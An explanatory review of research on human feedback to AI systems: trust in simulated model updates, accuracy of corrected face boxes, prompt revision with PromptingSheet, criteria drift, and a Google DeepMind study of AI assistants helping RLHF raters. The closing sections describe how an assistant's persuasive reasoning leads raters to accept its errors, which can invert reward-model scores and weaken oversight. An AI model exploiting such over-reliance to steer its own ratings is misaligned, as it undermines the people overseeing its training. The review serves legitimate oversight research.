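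Participants reviewed three rounds of 15 passages, with the classifier's accuracy again fixed at 80%. One group only reviewed the results, supposedly for quality control. A second group corrected the categories and rated the highlighted words, believing that the system would learn from this. A third group also edited the list of words and ranked them by importance. The classifier was real, but the researchers never retrained it.

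The first text experiment had 144 crowdworkers and the second had 94 computing students. In both, the kind of feedback had no significant effect on trust, estimated accuracy or how relevant people found the highlighted words. The groups averaged 48 people in the first experiment and 31 in the second, which may have been too few to detect an effect as small as the one from 2020.

Participants also believed that the unchanging classifier was getting better. In the first text experiment, their estimates of its accuracy rose in every round. They all saw the passages in the same order, so the later passages might have made the classifier look better. The second experiment therefore varied the order, and estimates still rose between the first round and the third. However, the round accounted for 17% of the variation in estimates in the first experiment and only 4.5% in the second. The fixed order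 may have caused part of the original rise, but the second experiment also used students instead of crowdworkers, which could also explain the difference.

With faces, by contrast, estimates fell between the first and third rounds, although accuracy was just as constant.

### Is subjectivity the reason?

Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to how subjective the feedback was. A face is either inside a box or it isn't, so correcting a box means repairing an obvious mistake. People can reasonably disagree about which five words best identify a passage as history, so editing those words may feel more like teaching the system to think as they do. Other studies have found that people like systems they can adjust to their preferences, and the researchers see their text results as a step in that direction.

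The changes over time appeared in every group, so the opportunity to shape the system cannot fully explain them. People who gave the text classifier no feedback and had not heard about any updates also thought it was improving. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people may have gradually come to accept the classifier's reasoning after seeing its highlighted words, which could also explain this group's belief. This would be an effect of the explanations, whether or not anyone could edit them.

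Two earlier experiments give a better test of the effect of feedback. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues recruited 180 crowdworkers for each experiment. Participants reviewed 20 emails that a classifier had sorted into hockey and baseball. Some could give no feedback, some confirmed or corrected the category, and some named the three words that should matter most. Half of each group also saw the three words that had most influenced the classifier. The researchers promised to use the feedback after the last email, but never did.

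In the first experiment, which used a weak classifier with about 76% accuracy, giving feedback raised trust and reduced frustration. Confirming or correcting a category is objective feedback, so on the subjectivity account it should have lowered trust or at least not raised it. Participants were asked whether they would trust the classifier and whether they would use it. Among those who saw no explanation, 73% to 77% of people who only confirmed or corrected categories answered favourably, compared with 50% to 57% of people who could give no feedback. Among those who saw explanations, the gap was much smaller, at 38% compared with 30% to 37%.

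The second experiment, which used a classifier that was about 95% accurate, conflicted with the theory in the opposite way. Asking people to name important words without showing them an explanation reduced their trust, even though the task is fairly subjective. Subjectivity may still affect trust, but these results show that it cannot be the only influence.

The face and text tasks also differed in when the extra work arose. People editing boxes had more to do only on the 18 of 90 images where the system was wrong, while people editing words could improve the list for any passage, including those the classifier had sorted correctly. If people remember the results they worked on, they would remember errors from the face task and a more balanced mix of results from the text task. This fits the researchers' original explanation without relying on subjectivity. An experiment could test it by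 asking people to adjust every box slightly, including the good ones.

Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that the highlighted words are another difference. The words showed why the classifier had chosen a category, whereas a box around a face is part of the answer and shows little about how the system found it. A direct test would require varying subjectivity within a single task, which the researchers also note they never did.

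### Errors that come early

In a training loop, a person may see most of a model's errors in the first rounds or, if training goes badly, in the last ones. If first impressions persist, the same errors could affect the person's feedback differently depending on when they appear.

In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) found such an effect with a tool for searching cooking videos, which used a real model trained to recognise actions, objects and places. Students used the tool to check whether kitchen staff followed certain rules, such as using pineapples on no more than three days a week. Four of the rules involved things the model recognised well, and four involved things it often got wrong. The researchers varied which set came first and whether the tool explained its results. They analysed data from 110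 participants.

People who saw the model's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about the rules, but they underestimated how well the model recognised the things it was good at and were less sure of their estimates. People who saw its strengths first understood those strengths better but made more mistakes, which the researchers attributed to over-reliance.

The experiment offers only indirect evidence of over-reliance. The group that saw strengths first reported using the explanations more, but the two groups ran similar numbers of searches per rule, and the researchers did not count how often people accepted a wrong result. Explanations did not remove the effect of order. They also made people more confident in predicting the model's output, but no more accurate. People were right about 60% of the time with or without explanations, compared with 50% for guessing.

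This task was quite different from correcting a model, because participants chose which videos to inspect and could not change the model's results or teach it anything. Checking a result also meant watching a video, and people have more reason to rely on a general impression of a system when checking it takes effort.

### How accurate the corrected boxes were

Pesenti and colleagues ran a larger study, again with faces, that measured the corrections themselves. They were motivated partly by Popordanoska's concern that a machine's choice of examples can mislead people about its quality. They also wanted to measure behaviour, because the trust people report often predicts poorly what they do.

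Participants saw blurred photographs, each with one face and one box, and had six seconds per image. They could confirm the box or click where it should go, but could not resize it. The researchers blurred the images because first impressions might not matter if the errors were obvious. They presented the box as the explanation for a classifier's decision that the photograph contained a face, although the classifier did not exist, as in the Honeycutt experiments.

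The first experiment had 359 participants and a single session of 40 images. The boxes were right on 60% of the images overall. Accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third. The second experiment had 354 participants and two sessions of 40 images. Accuracy in the first session was 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the group. After a five-second pause for a supposed update, everyone saw the same second session, with 60% accuracy.

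An appendix to the preprint of Pesenti and colleagues gives the measure of accuracy:

accuracy = area shared by the person's box and the true box / area of the true box

A perfectly placed box scores 1 and a box that misses the face scores 0. A box that is off by 13% of its width and 13% of its height scores 0.87 × 0.87, or about 0.76.

That was also the average score in the first experiment, and in the second session of the second experiment it was 0.78. People scored much higher on images chosen to be easy (0.88 and 0.89) than on difficult ones (0.62 and 0.66). They also placed boxes less accurately when the model's box was wrong than when it was right.

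Pesenti and colleagues call this feedback satisfactory, but its value for training depends on how accurate the boxes were before correction. The model's correct boxes matched the true ones exactly. Its wrong boxes either overlapped the true box by 25% or missed it completely, and the mix of the two gives the averages in the table.

| | Model's boxes, first experiment | People's boxes, first experiment | Model's boxes, second experiment | People's boxes, second experiment |
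|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images where the model was right | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Images where the model was wrong | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| All images | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

People improved the wrong boxes a great deal, but they also damaged the right ones. Overall the corrections helped, because the model was wrong on 40% of the images. With a better model they might not. In the first experiment, a person's response lowered the score of a right box by 0.20 on average and raised the score of a wrong one by 0.565 (from 0.125 to 0.69). If the model is wrong on a fraction e of the images, the loss equals the gain when

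0.20 · (1 − e) = 0.565 · e

which gives e = 0.26. The same calculation for the second experiment gives 0.24. If people behaved in the same way with a system that was wrong on 20% of the images, as in the Honeycutt experiments, the boxes would be less accurate after their corrections than before.

The design probably exaggerates this problem. A real detector's good boxes would not match the true ones perfectly, so people would have less to spoil. The blur and the time limit also made precise placement hard, and correct boxes on easy images still scored 0.92 and 0.94. People were also instructed to move a box if they could improve its position "even slightly", which encouraged changes. Moving a box took one click, the same as confirming it, so disagreeing took less effort here than in most explanatory interfaces.

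People showed little sign of accepting the model's box without correcting it. When it was wrong, their boxes overlapped it by an average of 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.31 in the second. Perfect corrections would have overlapped it by 0.13 and 0.19, because some of the wrong boxes covered part of the face. The extra overlap may reflect some anchoring, although an inaccurate click can also land on the model's box by chance.

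### How much the order mattered

The order of errors had only small effects within a session. The clearest was on difficult images where the model's box was wrong. Boxes from people who had seen many errors early on overlapped the model's box by 0.19, compared with 0.24 in each of the other groups. Early errors seem to have made people slightly less willing to follow the model when they could not see the face well. The result from the cooking videos was in the same direction but much stronger.

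The accuracy of the corrections hardly changed. In the first experiment, it averaged 0.76 when the model improved, 0.75 when it stayed the same and 0.76 when it got worse. On the images the model had got wrong, people whose model got worse placed boxes slightly better than people whose model stayed the same (0.70 compared with 0.67). They saw most of those images later in the session, so practice may have helped them. Pesenti and colleagues caution that the difference could be noise.

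The effect of order between sessions was negligible. All three groups scored 0.78 in the second session, and their agreement with the model ranged from 0.61 to 0.63. On wrong boxes, the scores were 0.68 for people who had seen the worst first session, 0.69 for the middle group and 0.70 for those who had seen the best.

Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has been updated. That would help training loops, but the experiment had no group that saw two sessions without an announced update, so it could not isolate the effect of the announcement. An impression that faded after the first few images would also make little difference to an average over 40 images.

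The much larger experiment by Beck and colleagues, on figures from company reports, had a similar result. Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong made no meaningful difference to how people handled the next seven. Neither study followed people's first impressions through a real model update.

The results may differ from those for the cooking videos because people could check the model more easily in the other two tasks, where the face or the table of figures was on the screen next to the suggestion. They could look at it instead of relying on their opinion of the system. Blur made the faces harder to check, and Pesenti and colleagues found their clearest order effect on the difficult images. This suggests that order could matter more in tasks like medical diagnosis, where the right answer is seldom obvious from a quick look.

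### Trust and the quality of feedback

Trust is an attitude to the whole system, while feedback quality depends on how the person handles each item. The two can affect each other, but one does not reliably predict the other. In Ghai's experiment, for example, the people who trusted the early classifier least agreed with it most often.

The Honeycutt experiments on faces show that trust can fall, but they do not report how accurately people redrew the boxes. Lower trust could have made people check more carefully or care less about the result. The only evidence on quality is that few people failed the researchers' minimum standard, which excluded anyone who correctly judged less than 75% of either the right or the wrong results. In 2020 this removed four of 157 people, so most participants could evidently tell when a box was wrong.

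Pesenti and colleagues measured both trust and the accuracy of corrections. Their participants rated the model at about 3.1 out of 7 in the first experiment and 3.4 in the second, which is below the midpoint, yet placed their boxes fairly well. The ratings were also nearly the same for every order of errors, so the questionnaire alone would have shown no effect of order, even though people who saw early errors relied less on the model for difficult images.

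People who trust a model less can also give better feedback. In the cooking study, people who saw weaknesses first underrated the model but made fewer mistakes. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people with a low opinion of AI were more accurate overall, although they rejected more correct suggestions.

Sceptical participants did better overall partly because four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong. With a model that is usually right, the same scepticism could do more harm than good. Detection also depended on the type of error. People caught 82% of errors in which someone had altered a digit, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Offering a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference, and neither a bonus nor scepticism can make up for knowledge that a person lacks.

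Trust still matters to anyone who runs a training loop, because users of an ordinary product can stop giving feedback or stop using the product. Honeycutt and colleagues mention train operators who switched off automatic alarms they distrusted, after which accidents increased. A loss of trust might therefore reduce the amount of feedback even if each correction remains as good as before. None of these studies measured that effect, because their participants had to respond to every item.

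### What a simulated update can test

In most of the experiments here that asked for feedback, the researchers told at least some participants that a model would learn from it, but did not change the model. They kept the model fixed because, if corrections improve a system, people may like it because it works better and not because they had a say in it. Honeycutt and colleagues make this criticism of earlier studies in which users preferred systems they could adjust. When everyone sees the same results, any difference between groups must come from the feedback task or from what people believe about it.

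A simulated update can therefore test how people react to being asked for corrections, and whether news of an update or the order of errors changes their behaviour. The model can be fictional for these purposes, provided that people believe in it. In the 2026 face experiment, they believed in it only moderately. Pesenti and colleagues, who promised an update only in their second experiment, did not report a similar measure of belief. They told people that the update would draw on feedback from many users, which may have weakened any sense of personal influence.

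However, when accuracy is fixed at 80% and the update is only pretended, feedback has no effect. The 2020 experiment also had a version that improved, but the improvement did not depend on what each person had corrected. If someone deleted several boxes from pictures of dogs, later rounds in a working loop should contain fewer boxes on dogs, and the person could see that the correction had worked. In the simulation, the next round might contain just as many boxes on dogs and fewer mistakes of some other kind. EluciDebug's users could watch a message change folders after they had edited a word. People may trust a system more when they can see the effect of their corrections, but the face experiments could not test this.

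Simulation also cannot show whether the corrections would have produced a better model. The box scores measure the quality of the training data, but a detector trained on slightly misplaced boxes might still perform well, or it might learn to place its own boxes badly. The same way of correcting can also have different effects as training proceeds. On the figures from the first Pesenti experiment, corrections would improve the boxes while the model was wrong on 40% of the images, but make them worse once its error rate had fallen below 26%. If the loop kept collecting corrections in the same way, the model could then stop improving or even get worse.

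Researchers could keep the control and still use a real loop by working with pairs of people. The first person's corrections would train a real model, round after round. The second person would see the same images and results and also make corrections, but the researchers would discard them. Both would see the same improvement, so any difference in trust would come from having caused the improvement. The researchers could also check whether the corrections improved the first person's model.

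## PromptingSheet: revising a labelling prompt without reference labels

The people who corrected face boxes could not improve anything, because no model had produced the boxes. With a language model, a correction can take effect within seconds and without training. The user rewrites the prompt, which contains the model's instructions, and the model labels the next items using the new version. In *Prompting in the Dark*, He, Naphade and Huang (2025) tested whether people who work this way end up with better labels.

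"Prompting in the Dark" introduces PromptingSheet, an add-on for Google Sheets in which people label texts with GPT-4o, read its labels and written explanations, and revise the prompt. The model's weights stay the same and only the prompt carries over between rounds, so users can read everything they have taught the model. The "dark" in the title refers to the lack of reference labels. Without a set of items whose right answers are known, users can't check whether a new prompt works better than the last one. Many participants said they normally write prompts this way, by trial and error.

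### One round of revision

The prompt has three parts: a description of the task, rules for each label, and labelled examples. A round has five steps.

1. Write. The user answers questions about the purpose and source of the data and writes rules for each label. GPT-4o turns the answers into an instruction, and PromptingSheet adds the rules and any examples.
2. Sample. PromptingSheet draws some texts from the dataset.
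3. Label. GPT-4o receives the prompt with each text and returns a label, followed by a short explanation.
4. Review. The user reads the results and enters a different label where they disagree. They can also turn a text into an example for the prompt, or keep it for the next round to see whether its label changes.
5. Revise. The user edits the description, rules or examples and starts again.

In a hypothetical example, GPT-4o labels the tweet "Shelves empty again, but the staff were lovely" as positive, with the explanation that the writer praises the staff. A user who considers the tweet neutral adds a rule that complaints mixed with praise are neutral. The rule also applies to "Lost my job today, but my neighbours have been wonderful", which the same user might call negative. Correcting one label can therefore make others wrong, as can happen when a user adjusts word weights in EluciDebug.

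The explanation may not help the user find the right rule, because PromptingSheet asks the model for the label first and the explanation second. LIME's word weights can also be wrong, but they at least come from tests of the classifier. A PromptingSheet user can test an explanation only by changing the prompt and labelling the text again.

### What 20 people achieved

He and colleagues recruited 20 people, nearly all of them graduate students. Most used language models daily, but only five had used one to label data. The participants rated tweets about COVID-19 on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive, and each revised their first prompt at least four times. The researchers randomly assigned them to see 10 or 50 tweets per round, with or without access to the explanations.

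At the end, everyone labelled the same 50 tweets by hand. Each person's labels were the standard for all of that person's prompts. A personal standard made sense because people read the tweets so differently. Their agreement averaged 0.25 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Group | Accuracy, first prompt | Accuracy after four revisions | People whose accuracy rose | People whose squared error fell |
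|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 0.542 | 0.553 | 9 | 8 |
| With explanations (8) | 0.590 | 0.563 | 2 | 4 |
| Without explanations (12) | 0.510 | 0.547 | 7 | 4 |
| 10 tweets per round (10) | 0.564 | 0.570 | 3 | 4 |
| 50 tweets per round (10) | 0.520 | 0.536 | 6 | 4 |

The average gain of 0.011 is about half a tweet out of 50. Nine people's prompts improved, ten got worse and one stayed the same, which is roughly what random changes would produce. The mean squared error, which penalises a label more the further it is from the person's own, rose from 0.782 to 0.810. Participants nevertheless gave the tool 6.4 out of 7 for helping them improve their prompts.

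These results come from a task that people could judge for themselves. In a pilot with scientific abstracts, the participant accepted nearly every label and suggested no changes, perhaps because the texts were too specialised.

He and colleagues conclude that reviewing 50 tweets per round works better than reviewing 10. A larger sample plausibly gives people a better idea of what the prompt gets wrong, but the evidence is weak. Six of the ten people who reviewed 50 tweets improved, compared with three of the ten who reviewed 10, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.37, Fisher's exact test). Average accuracy rose slightly in both groups.

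### Did the explanations do harm?

Two of the eight people with explanations improved, compared with seven of the 12 without. If explanations made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 20% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.197). On squared error, a larger share improved with explanations (four of eight) than without (four of 12).

He and colleagues found a significant upward trend in accuracy among people without explanations (p = 0.027). But they tested eight trends, and a standard correction for that many tests would require a p-value below about 0.006. They also tested each group separately and did not report a test of the difference between the groups.

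Two people randomly assigned to see explanations declined them, one from the start and one after the first round, and He and colleagues moved both to the other group. The groups were therefore no longer random, and people who decline explanations may differ from those who read them. Moving the two back would put ten people in each group, but the result would then depend on how those two did, which the paper does not report.

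| Of the two who declined | Improved, assigned to explanations | Improved, assigned to none | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither improved | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.07 |
| One improved | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.37 |
| Both improved | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 1.00 |

Another problem is that the groups started at different levels. The group with explanations began 0.08 ahead and was still 0.016 ahead after four revisions. If the initial gap arose by chance, both groups would tend to drift back towards the average, which would look like a decline in the group with explanations and an improvement in the other.

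He et al. attribute the early lead to chance, since people wrote their first prompts before they saw any explanation. However, those prompts were scored against labels that people made at the end of the session, after several rounds of reading explanations. If the explanations had moved people's judgement towards GPT-4o's, their final labels would match its output better under any prompt, including the first. The explanations could therefore have created part of the lead. They could also have made later revisions look worse, if people had written rules based on views they no longer held by the end.

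People without explanations made larger changes to their rules between rounds (p = 0.031), which also supports the idea that explanations hold people back. Perhaps a plausible reason for a label makes the label seem less likely to need correcting. But He and colleagues compared the size of the edits between groups and did not show that the individuals who changed more did better. Some participants valued the explanations, and one said they had prompted changes to the rules.

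### When the user's own standard moves

People who saw explanations also agreed more with each other in their final labels, with an average kappa of 0.333 compared with 0.193 for those who did not. He and colleagues infer that the explanations moved people towards the model's interpretation of the tweets. The higher accuracy of this group's first prompts is consistent with that, but both results come from the same small, rearranged groups.

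More agreement can also be a good sign. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases raised agreement among three human labellers from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most recent language models also agreed more with the humans, although two small models did worse with the longer instructions. The human labellers had deliberately adopted a shared definition, whereas the PromptingSheet participants were supposed to express their own judgement.

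*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* provides stronger evidence that a model can shift the standard used to judge it. On excerpts from community discussions, GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against labels made without its suggestions and 0.79 against labels made with them. With the suggestions, people marked 19 excerpts as showing a decision based on data, up from 4 without them, which would change what a researcher concluded from the labels. In that experiment the suggestions appeared beside the items being labelled, so the effect should be stronger than any carry-over from earlier tweets to new ones.

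A user's standard can also change for good reasons. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) named this criteria drift in a study of people grading a language model's outputs. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but discovered many of them only while grading. Five people added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, which is ordinary learning. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria to fit the model's behaviour, which makes the model look better without improving it. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the related question of whether people's criteria really develop or just reflect the particular outputs they saw.

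To measure drift, the same person must label the same items twice, once before the loop and once after. The invented figures below show why.

| | Accuracy against labels made before | Accuracy against labels made after |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 60% | 66% |
| Final prompt | 60% | 66% |

In this case, the revisions achieved nothing, and the user's labels moved closer to the model's. Scoring the first prompt against the early labels and the final prompt against the late ones would still show a gain of six points. He et al. collected only the late labels, so they could not distinguish a change in the prompts from a change in the users. Collecting only early labels would not solve this problem either, because a prompt that follows a user's improved understanding can lose accuracy against labels the user would now reject.

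### Reference labels as a safeguard

He et al. recommend that people label 50 to 100 items before prompting. To keep these labels from restricting exploration, they suggest that the software hide them, show only a score, and invite the user to relabel from time to time, which would also reveal drift.

A set of this size can reveal a bad revision but is too small to confirm a small improvement. Suppose two prompts are equally good, but on 20 of 100 items one is right and the other wrong. Either prompt is equally likely to be right on each of those items, so the difference in their scores has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 points. Chance alone can produce a gap of up to about nine points, or about 12 points with 50 items and the same rate of disagreement. People who choose among many revisions by their scores on the same labels may also overfit to those labels, as Wu's participants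 did when they chose words for a film-review classifier.

The shortage of labels also limited automatic prompt improvement. He et al. tried DSPy, a program that searches for better instructions or examples and scores each candidate on labelled data. They gave it the examples participants had collected, which averaged 2.5 after the first revision and 11 by the end. After the first revision, one of its four methods reached 0.565, while the participants' own prompts averaged 0.536. By the end of the session, all four methods scored between 0.528 and 0.535, below the participants' 0.546. With 11 labelled examples, a single tweet changes a candidate's score by nine points, so the program has little basis for choosing between prompts.

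### Labelling examples, writing rules or prompting

Writing a prompt is only one way to teach a classifier, and Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, compared it with two others. They asked 37 people with no programming experience to build filters for unwanted YouTube comments about gun control. Each person first labelled 100 comments as a test set, then spent 15 minutes with each of three systems, in random order:

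- In the first, people labelled comments chosen by uncertainty sampling, and the system retrained a naive Bayes classifier on the labels.
- In the second, they wrote rules from lists of words, such as removing a comment that contains both an insult and the name of a political party.
- In the third, they described unwanted comments in a prompt for GPT-4 and could add examples.

The prompts gave the best F1 scores, 0.14 higher than labelling and 0.11 higher than rules, but accuracy barely differed between the three systems. Recall was 0.21 higher with prompts than with labelling. The average person wanted to remove 35 of the 100 test comments, so the prompts caught about seven more of them than labelling did. For accuracy to stay about the same, the prompts must also have removed about seven more comments that the person wanted to keep. Whether that makes a better filter depends on whether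 the user is more bothered by seeing unwanted comments or by losing wanted ones.

Prompts also worked fastest, reaching 95% of their best average F1 score within five minutes, but they improved little after that. People made fewer changes to their prompts over time but kept labelling examples and adding words to rules. One participant pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, but the filter still let it through. These findings and the PromptingSheet results suggest that a first prompt captures most of what people can easily put into words, and that later revisions add much less.

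Participants had no clear favourite among the three systems. They found labelling easiest when they could recognise unwanted comments but not define them, and rated it less demanding than writing rules or prompts. Rules suited specific topics, such as a distressing news event, and prompts suited general preferences that people could already describe. Some participants mixed the methods by writing prompts that resembled rules or were full of examples.

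Wang and colleagues left written explanations out of the prompting system because earlier studies had found that they could be inaccurate and confusing. The system showed only which part of the user's prompt had caused a comment's removal. The experiment therefore compares ways of giving feedback and does not measure the effect of explanations.

### Letting users correct the model's reasons

A later tool, *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025), uses explanations more directly. Sixteen people chose which of the model's mistakes they wanted to fix. The model explained why it had made each mistake, and the user could edit the explanation to say what they had meant. The software then proposed changes to individual rules, tested them on 20 comments the user had already labelled, and showed the best changes for approval.

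Over three rounds, accuracy rose from 0.570 to 0.638 on 100 other comments that participants had labelled beforehand. An automatic optimiser that started from the same prompts and had no further human input reached 0.630. Human guidance therefore made little measurable difference to accuracy, although all 16 participants preferred to give it. They may have valued corrections that a test on 100 comments could not show, or overrated changes they had made themselves.

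Unlike most PromptingSheet users, these participants ended up with better prompts. The software checked each proposal against reference labels before anyone saw it, and the task had only two categories. Since the automatic optimiser did about as well, the labels are a more likely reason for the gain than the editable explanations. But one participant changed some of the labels during the session after deciding that certain comments should not have been caught.

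### Asking experts before showing them an answer

In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a team including two of PromptingSheet's creators, tested which kind of expert feedback improves a prompt most. They worked with two education experts on a codebook, a set of definitions and rules for labelling what tutors say to students. The codebook had 29 categories, plus one for remarks that fitted none of them.

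The researchers gave an early version of the codebook to six language models from different companies, which labelled 6,595 remarks. They then looked for remarks on which the models disagreed, much as query by committee does in active learning. If pᵢ is the share of the six models that chose category i, the disagreement score is

D = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ 6

The score is 0 when all six models agree and 1 when each gives a different label. An even split between two categories gives 0.39, and an even split between three gives 0.61.

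The experts used the disputed remarks in three ways. They edited revisions a model had proposed, answered a model's questions about the boundaries between categories, or labelled disputed remarks and wrote down their reasons. After the last two tasks, a language model rewrote the codebook from the experts' input. The six models then applied each new codebook to 4,032 other remarks that the experts had labelled.

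| Source of the codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early version, unrevised | | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model alone | | 53.1% |
| Experts edited a model's revisions | 53 minutes | 52.0% or 53.7% |
| Experts answered a model's questions | 179 minutes | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Experts labelled disputed remarks and gave reasons | 169 minutes | 64.9% |
| Experts' own revision over six months | about 300 hours | 57.8% |

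Where the table gives more than one figure, the researchers built several codebooks from the same feedback. For edited revisions, one codebook kept the original wording of the categories the experts did not review, and the other used the model's wording.

In PromptingSheet, editing a finished proposal was the task closest to reviewing a model's output, and it achieved almost nothing. In the most successful task, judging actual remarks, the experts saw neither the models' labels nor their explanations, so the models' answers could not anchor them. But anchoring cannot explain the whole difference between the tasks, because the experts did not see the models' labels when they answered questions either. Judging actual remarks may have drawn out distinctions that are hard to state in general terms. It also gave the rewriting model 120 expert labels, and no condition tested those labels without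 the written reasons.

The comparison with the six-month codebook is less favourable to the new method than it looks, because the experts gave this feedback after finishing the six months of work, which included labelling all 4,032 test remarks. They also completed the three tasks in the same order, with labelling last. He and colleagues therefore show that three hours of feedback can yield more useful instructions when the experts already know the material, but they don't show that it can replace the time spent learning it.

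## Google DeepMind's rater study: which kind of AI help improves human ratings

Unlike someone who revises a labelling prompt, people who rate a chatbot's answers can't read everything they have taught it, because their judgements reach the chatbot through a second model that learns to predict them. Some answers are hard to judge, so researchers are testing AI assistants that help the raters. If the help misleads raters, their mistakes can affect the chatbot's training. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (October 2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared nine kinds of AI help for fact-checking. Quotations from web pages improved raters' accuracy, but showing the AI's reasoning and verdict together led them to accept more of its errors.

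### How ratings train a language model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first rate or rank a language model's answers. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Training then adjusts the language model so that the reward model gives its answers high scores.

The reward model gives each answer a score, r. In the usual version, it predicts that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

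P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If 70% of raters choose A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85.

Suppose A is accurate and B contains a false claim. Careless rating might lower the share of raters who choose A to 60%. The score gap shrinks to 0.41, but A still scores higher. Now suppose an assistant argues convincingly for the false claim, and only 45% choose A. The gap becomes −0.20, and training pushes the language model towards the false claim. Collecting more ratings won't fix this if every rater gets the same bad advice.

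### The raters and the assistant

Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority verdict counted as the correct answer. The raters in the experiments came from Prolific, an online recruitment service, and had no special fact-checking skill. They could search the web, and the instructions warned those with an assistant that it could be wrong.

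The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on fact-checks written by a separate group of people. It worked in five steps:

1. Split the sentence into claims, such as "strawberries contain vitamin C" and "the amount is a large part of what an adult needs".
2. Search the web for pages that support or contradict each claim.
3. Select quotations from the results. Software checked that each one matched the source word for word.
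4. Explain whether the quotations support each claim, for instance by comparing the 58.8 mg of vitamin C in 100 g of strawberries with an adult's daily requirement of 40 mg.
5. Give a verdict. The sentence counts as accurate only if every claim does.

The researchers ran the assistant 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs. The most common verdict became its answer, and the share of correctly formatted runs that gave that verdict became its confidence. A reward model trained on people's preferences between fact-checks then chose one of the runs with that verdict, and raters saw only that run. When the verdict was wrong, raters therefore saw the highest-scoring case for it, which may have made the assistant more persuasive than a randomly chosen run would have.

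Jain and colleagues tested a working AI assistant with real raters, but they do not report training any model on the ratings. The experiments measure the quality of the feedback, so any effect on a language model is an inference.

### Accuracy when the assistant was right and when it was wrong

A higher average accuracy can hide raters' over-reliance on the assistant, as Bridgers pointed out in a 2024 talk, *Scalable Oversight*. The study therefore reported raters' accuracy separately for sentences the assistant got right and sentences it got wrong.

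Ten groups rated sentences, one without help and nine with different parts of the assistant's output. Every group that saw quotations also saw the search results. The main comparison covered 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower. Its verdict was right on 60.5% of them. Table entries marked "about" are estimates from the study's averages and regression coefficients.

| What raters saw | Accuracy, all 280 | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
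|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations and reasoning, with or without confidence | Slightly higher than no help | Higher | Lower, not significantly |
| Verdict | Slightly higher | Higher | Lower, not significantly |
| Verdict and confidence | Slightly higher | Higher | About 53% |
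| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Slightly higher | 84% | About 46% |
| Two opposed fact-checks | 64.9% | About 69% | About 59% |

Raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict did best when the assistant was right and worst when it was wrong. According to the label-error formula, showing raters both reduces the number of wrong ratings as long as the assistant is wrong on less than about 47% of the items. In this study it was wrong on 39.5%, so there were slightly fewer wrong ratings overall.

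The remaining errors make the gain look less attractive. Unaided raters would make about 92 errors on the 280 sentences, 43 of them on sentences the assistant also got wrong. With the assistant's reasoning and verdict, they would make about 85, but 61 of these would match the assistant's. Such shared errors can reverse the reward model's scores. Majority voting is also unlikely to correct them when fewer than half of the individual ratings are right. The assistant and the replies under review both came from Gemini models, so they may have shared some mistakes, although the study did not test this.

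The evidence that raters over-relied on the assistant when it gave reasoning with a verdict is strong (p < 0.001). The evidence that quotations help is weaker. Their advantage over no help had a p-value of 0.023, but this was one of nine such comparisons, and quotations were not significantly better overall than reasoning with a verdict. The results are too imprecise to show which single addition to a verdict causes over-reliance. Raters did significantly worse on the assistant's errors when the verdict came with a confidence level, but at least one version without a significant effect had a coefficient almost as large (−0.343 versus −0.356).

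### Why quotations misled raters less

Raters given a quotation must still decide whether it supports the sentence, but they can often do so just by reading the two together. Checking a chain of reasoning can take as much work as repeating the fact-check. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes the same difficulty in an earlier experiment, in which an AI proposed exits from mazes. Turn-by-turn directions did not reduce over-reliance, because following them was as complex as solving the maze.

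The quotations may also have been sound when the verdict was wrong. Jain and colleagues sorted sentences by the assistant's final verdict, without checking whether its evidence supported the correct one. Some raters could therefore have used good evidence to reach a better conclusion than the assistant did, a limitation Jain and colleagues acknowledge. A stricter test would use sentences for which the quotations were misleading.

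Knowing an AI's answer can change how people interpret what they find when they check it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Some took finding no contradictory information as confirmation.

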